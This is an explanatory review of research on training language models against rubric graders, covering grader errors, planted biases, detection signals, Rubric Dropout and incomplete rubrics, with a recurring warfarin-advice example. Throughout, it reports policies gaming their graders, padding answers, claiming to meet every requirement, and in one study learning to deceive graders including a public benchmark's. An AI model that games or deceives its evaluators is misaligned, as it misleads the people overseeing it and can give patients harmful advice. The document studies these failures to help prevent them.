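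The grader was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was no more capable than the policy, but it could see the rubric and the reference plan. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, in which the grader has information the policy never sees. Goel and colleagues also had their grader check each relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. Because the grader tended to be lenient, they told it to list weaknesses before marking.

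Early versions of the policy wrote longer and longer plans, since a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers therefore penalised plans of more than 750 words. In *Autorubric* (2026), by contrast, a small model trained on expert-checked criteria for following instructions wrote answers a third shorter, while its rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of the model using the same 81 prompts they scored it on.

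For the human evaluation, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, and the work took 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time overall, but not on every question:

| Question | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1 |
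| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4 |
| Which is more thorough and robust? | 72.5 |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7 |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4 |

Experts' average ratings of the plans rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training. Training with a grader no stronger than the policy therefore led to plans that experts preferred, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. But the supervision also came from the scientists who had written the papers, through the rubrics. The experts judged 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan. They did not carry out any of the plans, so their view of the likely outcomes is a prediction.

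The weakness in feasibility matches a flaw in the grader's scoring. During training, the grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, rated them as less so. After about 120 training steps, the policy's overall score from its own grader kept rising, but its score from Claude no longer rose with it. Goel and colleagues chose the version from step 100. They could make this check because a stronger grader existed, and they note that developers of the most capable models would need human experts instead.

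Training with the rubric reward worked better than training the model to copy good plans. In tests on a smaller model, with Claude grading, training on the reference plans cut the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 3.4%. Rubric training raised it to 29.7%, or to about 20% when the researchers removed either the goal-specific criteria or the general guidelines. For medicine and other sciences, the evidence comes only from models grading with the same kind of rubric. On the machine-learning plans, those models agreed only modestly with the human experts (kappa 0.297), so their scores are better evidence of an average improvement than of the quality of any single plan.

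At least one developer of leading models has used the method too. According to Goel and colleagues, the team behind Kimi, a family of Chinese models, trained them on prompt-specific rubrics to improve their writing.

### Choosing between finished answers

Rubric scores are also useful without training, for picking the best of several answers. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project's code and wrote a rubric of about 20 criteria. GPT-5 then scored 16 candidate fixes against the rubric without running them, and the highest-scoring fix went through hidden tests. The table shows how often the chosen fix passed, for fixes written by two models.

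| How the fix was chosen | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-Coder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| By running tests that Claude wrote | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| By GPT-5, without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| By GPT-5, with the rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The evaluator here was a set of tests that neither the grader nor the rubric's writer had seen, so shared preferences about answers can't explain the gain. Much of the gain came from exploring the code before writing the rubric. When Claude wrote the rubric from the problem description alone, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, that is slightly worse than GPT-5 did with no rubric. A criterion written from the description alone might require a change to "the file that generates HTML" for a certain feature, whereas one written after exploring the code could name the exact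 class.

The scores also agreed well with the tests. In a pair of one passing and one failing fix, the passing fix scored higher about 89% of the time. Some fixes passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 reviewed the objections to these fixes and classed 54% as useful, often because the fix had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. This was one model's judgment of another's criteria, so it is weaker evidence than the test results.

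Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, and their results may not carry over to training. A policy in training can learn from each round of scores what the grader wrongly accepts, but the models that wrote the 16 fixes had never received a score from the rubric.

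## How do models in training exploit a grader's mistakes?

A grader that wrongly accepts a few answers in a hundred does limited harm when it marks finished work. In training, the model learns to produce more of whatever scored well, so if the grader repeatedly accepts the same kind of wrong answer, that kind can grow to a large share of the model's answers.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose the policy is learning to answer the man on warfarin. It names the signs of bleeding in 5% of its replies, and the grader always accepts these. In another 20% it says only "see a doctor if anything seems wrong", and the grader wrongly accepts half of these. Accepted vague replies then make up 10% of all replies, twice the share of good ones, and training makes vague replies more common. A good reply still scores higher on average, but if vague replies become much more common than good ones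 early in training, the policy may write too few good ones to learn from.

Random errors are less dangerous than consistent ones because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy's true score ended at 0.82 when the grader made random errors 5% of the time, 0.68 at 15%, and only slightly lower, 0.64, at 30%. A policy can learn to trigger a consistent error, although *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that it must be able to produce the answers that trigger it.

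Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can predict which error a policy will exploit first. They trained a small model on maths problems, with a grader's verdict as its only reward. Before this training, they had taught the model to give occasional worthless answers of 14 kinds that some graders accept. For each kind, they calculated what they call its exposure:

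exposure = how often the model gives the answer × how often the grader accepts it

If the model gives a worthless answer 4% of the time and the grader accepts it half the time, a training step with 256 answers produces about five false credits. In 12 of the main runs, the model began to exploit its grader, and each time it started with the kind of answer that had the highest exposure. That kind also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

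A grader's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a grader with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related grader with 0.933 accuracy in only one. The more accurate grader accepted more of the worthless answers.

Exploitation also occurred only on problems that the model usually got wrong. In Lyu and colleagues' version of GRPO, a single accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if the grader accepts six of the eight, each gets only about 0.5. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one rewarded in its group, so it has a large effect. This is a bad sign for oversight, which matters most on hard tasks. However, the model almost never gave the worthless answers until the researchers taught it to, and without that preparation it did not exploit the grader in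 300 steps.

A grader's errors are worse when they recur across many prompts than when they are isolated. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a grader that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At the start, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. By the end, this had fallen to 2.5% when the grader accepted a different wrong answer on every problem, but was 16% when it accepted the same wrong answer on all of them. The rise from 13% to 16% could be chance, but the difference between 2.5% and 16% is clear, and the grader had the same number of errors in both cases.

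Many rubrics share general criteria, such as "uses clear language" or "well-organized". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a low-effort way of satisfying one of these criteria earns points on every prompt whose rubric includes it.

### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues followed this process in medicine and science. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's rubrics, using about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one copy and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded another. Every 25 training steps, the reference panel of three leading models marked each copy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel's marks had no effect on training.

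To measure what the policy had just learned, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader marked as met at one check but had marked as unmet at the check before. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If GPT-4o-mini newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 9 of those points, the exploitation rate is 45%. A credit that only two of the three panel members reject does not count, so the researchers treat the rate as a lower bound.

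| Training grader | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, most of the policy's apparent progress late in training was therefore false. Its score from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while its medical score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate may have risen partly because real improvements ran out, which would make false credits a larger share of the new credits.

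Larger models exploited the weak grader at a rate similar to that of smaller ones, even though they wrote better answers by the panel's standards. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers from models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

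### Three kinds of false credit

The four main runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations, then described in one sentence why the training grader had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these descriptions into three types. In replies to the man on warfarin, they might look like this:

| Error | Share of false credits | Criterion | What the reply does |
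|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | Names a sign of bleeding and tells him to get urgent care if he notices it | Names black stools but does not say what to do about them |
| Inferred content | 34.6% | Tells him to keep taking warfarin unless his doctor says otherwise | Mentions his next warfarin blood test but never gives this advice |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Says that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | Says that some painkillers do not mix with blood thinners |

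In each example, the reply is on the right topic, and a generous reader could fill in what's missing. But the man may not know that black stools can be an emergency, and if he doesn't, a reply that doesn't tell him to get urgent care has failed him.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both graders made nearly the same mix of errors. This mix also barely changed between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general rather than the weaknesses of one model. Some of the similarity may arise because the same models described and sorted every error.

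Rubric writers could probably prevent some of these errors by splitting any criterion that requires two things, so that the grader has to mark each part separately. In the largest subgroup, which makes up 32.9% of all false credits, the reply provides only one of the two things the criterion requires.

### Knowing when to stop

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues write that it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss is about 19% based on the scores they list. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

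Even the policy trained with the weak grader finished above its starting score on HealthBench, but GPT-5.4 preferred the original model's answers when it compared the two without a rubric. The HealthBench score peaked about halfway through training, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The panel's score did reveal the peak, but computing it requires three of the most capable models to mark every criterion at every check.

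Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which they calculate from the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then measure how probable those same answers are for the policy with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of [log P(token without the rubric) − log P(token with the rubric)]

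A token is a word or part of a word. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, that token contributes ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write what the rubric requires without being given it. The calculation doesn't use the training grader, so the grader's false credits can't raise the result directly.

This works because the policy can already write good answers when it has the rubric. Before any training, the panel scored such answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, well above any score the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini later reached without the rubric. Training had to teach the policy what to include when it didn't have the rubric.

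In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap levelled off or reversed partway through training. For the three sizes of medical policy, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel score, while stopping where the training score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The benefit was small because the panel's score had mostly levelled off by then. The gap doesn't identify which criteria the policy is exploiting, and using it assumes that the rubric fully describes a good answer.

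### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, a grader's biases are mixed together and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a single known bias to a grader:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from a model that applies the rubric normally. The value of b is 1 if the answer has a planted feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a fixed format, blessings and self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of detailed instructions called VerInstruct.

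The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, so its proxy reward kept rising while its clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it. The researchers dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which two signals had both passed set thresholds: the difference between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

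| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, the policy was slower to exploit features with lower odds ratios. A likely reason is that training on good answers also makes their incidental features more common. If so, the biases a policy exploits soonest are also the hardest to notice, because at first they look like part of a good answer. Six runs are too few to establish this.

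Once a model began exploiting a feature, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing. When asked directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

Exploiting a grader's bias could leave a model scoring lower than it did before training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise. The other two biases that it exploited on HealthBench removed most of the gain from training, leaving it at 43.2 and 44.4.

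Knowing when the exploitation began also let the researchers test ways of detecting it. They built an AI agent that compares answers from different stages of training, using only the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores. The best version's estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 training steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The agent would probably do worse in real training, where biases overlap and may be subtler than a planted one.

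### When the stronger grader is fooled too

The studies so far mostly use a stronger model to reveal what a weaker grader missed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can fail. They treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, as the gold standard and trained smaller models to reproduce its scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. They then trained policies against each of these smaller graders and used GPT-OSS-120B to score the policies' outputs.

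Policies trained with graders that did not reason eventually earned nearly perfect scores in training, while their scores from the gold standard rose and then fell. A larger grader delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Rubrics that the gold standard wrote for a 14-billion-parameter grader raised the grader's agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7 (out of 100), but the policies still learned to exploit the grader.

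With reasoning graders, one high-scoring policy learned to deceive graders instead of doing what users asked. The gold standard's scores had kept rising throughout training, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the policy's answers. The same behaviour also deceived GPT-4.1, the grader for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. A policy with only eight billion parameters scored 89.6% on creative writing in that benchmark, ahead of several leading models of the time. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to catch the behaviour, but none of the new versions worked.

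A rising score from a stronger grader is therefore not enough to show that a policy is improving. A panel of models from three companies is harder to exploit than a single model. Mahmoud and colleagues also used HealthBench as a separate check, but models graded that too. Reading a sample of the answers is an easy extra precaution, at least where people can judge them.

### Better graders and extra criteria

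In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the stronger grader cut false credits about sevenfold, the largest effect shown by any remedy discussed here. But it costs more to run, and during training it has to mark every answer. Yang and colleagues checked their results with a stronger grader that cost 20 times as much per token as their training grader, so they could afford to use it only occasionally.

When no stronger grader is available, developers can train a grader on expert judgements. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, using experts' marks and written reasons. The model's F1 score against human marks rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723).

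Early in their experiments, He and colleagues noticed that the policy had started to claim in its answers that they met every requirement. They added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires that the answer is not cut off. An answer earned a reward only if it met every criterion. With a weighted sum, an answer that failed these two could still have earned points for the rest.

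After training, Llama 4 Maverick met all the criteria on 58.1% of the prompts in the AdvancedIF benchmark, up from 51.4%. He et al. write that the extra criteria fully addressed the exploitation, but they support this only with examples and don't report how often it happened with and without those criteria. The higher benchmark score reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show whether the extra criteria stopped the exploitation.

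Extra criteria also work only against tricks that someone has already noticed. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of worthless answer that the model had first used to exploit the grader. The model switched to another kind, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Correcting some grader errors helps much more than correcting others. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, corrections that removed the same number of grader errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. The better corrections targeted wrong answers that the model gave on many different problems. Developers could look for such answers before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs defects before training, but in the rubric instead of the grader.

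### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time. Within a step, the grader scores all the answers to a prompt on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The method doesn't require a list of known tricks.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded Qwen's answers on two tests with full rubrics, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The best and late scores in the table are Claude's, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600. False credits are criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected, as a share of all criteria over the same period. All results are percentages.

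| Field | Criteria left out | Best score | Late score | False credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout (leaving out some of the rubric's criteria) slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were left out. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer.

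The gain in medicine may not be real. Nearly all the results come from single runs, but the researchers repeated one medical experiment with a four-billion-parameter model. Its late score was 23.2 without dropout, and 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other with half the criteria dropped, so the improvement did not repeat. The gain in science is larger and more convincing, since late scores rose at all three model sizes tested.

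Leaving out criteria at random works less well when several criteria ask for the same thing. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being left out, at least one still rewards the trick seven times in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and leaving out whole groups. With the eight-billion-parameter model, this added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the result with no intervention.

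The best scores were similar with and without dropout, which suggests that stopping training early is a simpler remedy. A developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have a policy that scored 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, better than the late scores with dropout. But finding the peak required regular checks by a stronger grader, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

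## What goes wrong when the rubric leaves something out?

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad answer full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the reply loses no marks for the mistake, and a stronger grader would give it the same score.

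Training a model against a rubric makes the rubric's omissions matter more. The model can raise its score by sacrificing unscored qualities for scored ones, without exploiting grader errors. Long before anyone trained a model on a rubric, economists worked out when the same thing happens in human jobs.

### Paying for part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward some of the work. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills the tests cover.

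Their simplest model concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then contains no bonus for finishing on time, under three conditions:

- the builder's effort costs the same whichever task it goes to, so it can move freely between them;
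- a job done without any care is worthless, however punctual;
- the builder will do some work for a flat wage.

With any bonus for punctuality, the builder would put all their effort into being on time, and the job would be worth nothing. On a flat wage, the builder has no reason to neglect either task and will divide their effort as the homeowner asks.

Under weaker conditions, some bonus can be worthwhile. If only the first of two tasks is measurable, the best bonus for it is

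B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

or less, if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly effort on the second task raises its own cost. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, sometimes to zero. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

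The comparison with rubric training is loose because a model earns no wage and does not get tired. The closest equivalent to a flat wage is leaving the model as it was before rubric training, when its replies were already somewhat accurate. The formula still identifies what matters most, which is whether the rewarded quality competes with the one the rubric omits. Learning more medicine might make a model's replies both more complete and more accurate, while packing more claims into each reply might make them more complete but less accurate.

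### Optimising an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the same problem for an AI system that never stops changing the world to raise its reward. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the result eventually becomes worse than any given level. The attributes must draw on shared resources, so that nobody can raise one indefinitely without lowering another. Each attribute must also bring diminishing returns, so that each further unit is worth less relative to the resources it uses. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough to outweigh all the gains.

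Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate an example in which a recommendation system is rewarded for advertising revenue and user engagement. The total value to the designer rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices content variety and community well-being.

They also show that a person can keep the system useful by changing the reward as it works. At each stage, the reward should cover the attributes where one more unit of resources would do the most good. The guarantee holds only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The person must also know how much every attribute matters, including those the current reward omits. Developers who revise rubrics during training follow the same idea, but they usually lack that knowledge.

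### Ten units of effort

A small calculation shows how this could happen with a rubric. Suppose a policy has ten units of effort to divide between coverage, c, and accuracy, p. The true quality of its reply is √c + √p, so the two matter equally and have diminishing returns. The rubric gives most of its points for coverage and scores the reply 0.9√c + 0.1√p.

| Coverage | Accuracy | Rubric score | True quality |
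|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.56 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.69 | 4.24 |
| 9.88 | 0.12 | 2.86 | 3.49 |

The last row shows the highest rubric score the policy can reach. If a policy starts with too little coverage, its true quality rises until it reaches the even split. From there to the last row, its rubric score rises by 28% while its true quality falls by 22%. Because the score rises throughout, you can't tell from it when true quality starts to fall, even though every mark is correct.

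Accuracy cannot fall below zero in this example, which limits the damage. Even a rubric that omitted accuracy would leave the quality at √10, or about 3.16. Medical advice can be much worse, because a false statement can do more harm than no answer.

Training might also increase the total amount of work the policy can do. If that total rose from ten units to 16.4, the policy's replies under the same lopsided rubric would be about as good as they were at the original even split. Whether rubric training makes a model better or worse therefore depends on how much the model learns as well as on what the rubric omits.

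### Preferences with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two training graders. The three models in the reference panel compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubrics, but the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

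The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without a rubric. These are the average ratings, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
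| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three panel members gave the trained model lower overall ratings, and each preferred the original on at least 68% of the prompts.

A better training grader reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. The rating fell by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, and by about 1.0 and 0.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Grader error therefore caused part of the harm, but even the best of these policies, the science one trained with GPT-OSS-120B, won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

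The panel that rated answers "without a rubric" still had instructions to consider five named qualities, including conciseness, to count false claims, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions amount to a second, more general rubric that emphasises what the first one neglected, and the two sets of priorities clearly conflict. Patients would plausibly prefer the second, but only models compared these answers.

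### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the kind of criteria the rubrics contain. Presence-based criteria reward a reply for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false or invented claim. When a model classified 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%.

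The next table shows, as percentages, each category's share of the weight and how often the replies met its criteria. The last two categories are absence-based.

| What the criterion checks | Weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Uses a certain style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
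| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Is factually correct | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

Overall, the replies met 42.5% of presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. A line like "consult your doctor before taking any medicine" meets a disclaimer criterion on almost any medical question, but the man on warfarin can't learn from it which painkiller to avoid.

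The average reply also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and replies contained more false claims. The researchers compared replies to the same prompt at different stages of training, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would distort a comparison across prompts. Replies that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). The number of these criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01).

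So the model seems to have made more errors because the criteria led it to make more claims, not because it became more careless about each one. If one claim in ten is false, a reply with 20 claims has two errors and a reply with 50 has five. Under the panel's instructions, a reply with one or two errors scored 5 for factual correctness, and one with five or more scored 1. The number of errors matters even in a long reply, because a patient can act on one false claim about a drug however many true ones surround it.

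On HealthBench, where absence-based criteria make up 22.5% of the weight, the same trained model's overall rating fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it, because the model had trained on the other rubrics in both cases. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave the obvious experiment, changing the balance of criteria and retraining, for later work.

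### Changing the reward

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came close to that experiment. They point out that a normal rubric score mainly measures recall. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, so each part of a reply must be factually correct and necessary.

With the ordinary reward, the trained policy beat its starting model in 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub's medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. This matches the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. With FORK, the figures rose to 68.0% and 74.1%. The replies covered about as much of the rubric as before but were shorter.

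These results are good evidence that the missing precision caused much of the harm. But FORK still relies on the rubric to decide what counts as necessary. A warning about herbal remedies would be valuable to the man on warfarin, but if his rubric never mentions them, FORK could treat the warning as padding.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training again raised coverage but made replies less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged on physicians' criteria that training had not used. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of the loss, so length by itself seems to be a symptom rather than the cause. Grouping the criteria, so that a reply earned credit for a group only by meeting all of it, recovered a third of the loss with the wording of every criterion unchanged. Some of what looks like a missing criterion is therefore a fault in the weighted sum, which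 lets minor points make up for a critical omission.

### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence from human judges comes from programming, where automatic tests serve as the rubric. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgement of people who read the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged none ready for the project to accept. All four passing submissions included too few tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each passing submission, about a third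 of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task.

That was a very small sample, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68%. METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness.

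After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed. Some broke the project's conventions or were needlessly long, and others damaged code elsewhere or did not solve the original problem. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study, so the real gap might be larger.

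The tests do not cover these faults, but their results were correct for what they did cover. Neither study trained a model on the tests, so the studies show that the tests are an incomplete measure, but not that optimising for them made the code worse. METR found that acceptance by maintainers improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test results from one model to the next. It calls this weak evidence, and the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that led the field at their release. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments.

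An incomplete rubric does not always make the work worse overall. Goel and colleagues tested rubric training more directly, by having experts judge research plans, and the result was more encouraging. The experts mostly preferred the trained model's plans. The reward included a length limit and a check for overlooked flaws, so it covered some of what Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics left out.

### Adding penalties or an overall rating

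The most obvious fix is to add more absence-based criteria. In the effort example, raising the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowering the weight on coverage to 0.7 increases true quality from 3.49 to 4.15 when the policy maximizes its score. Imperfect weights can still prevent most of the loss.

However, accuracy is much harder to measure than coverage. To check that a reply contains no false medical statements, a grader has to know medicine or look up every claim, and a rubric was supposed to spare lay graders that work. This difficulty may be why adding penalties to RubricHub's rubrics made training less effective. Mahmoud and colleagues add that a rubric writer can list the facts a reply should contain, but not all the ways it might mislead.

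*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attaches a failure clause to each group of criteria, and a reply earns nothing for the group if the clause applies. For the man on warfarin, the clause might be "recommends a product that interacts with warfarin". This would cover St John's wort without naming it, as long as the grader knew about the interaction or could look it up. The reply also couldn't make up for the mistake by meeting other criteria in the same group.

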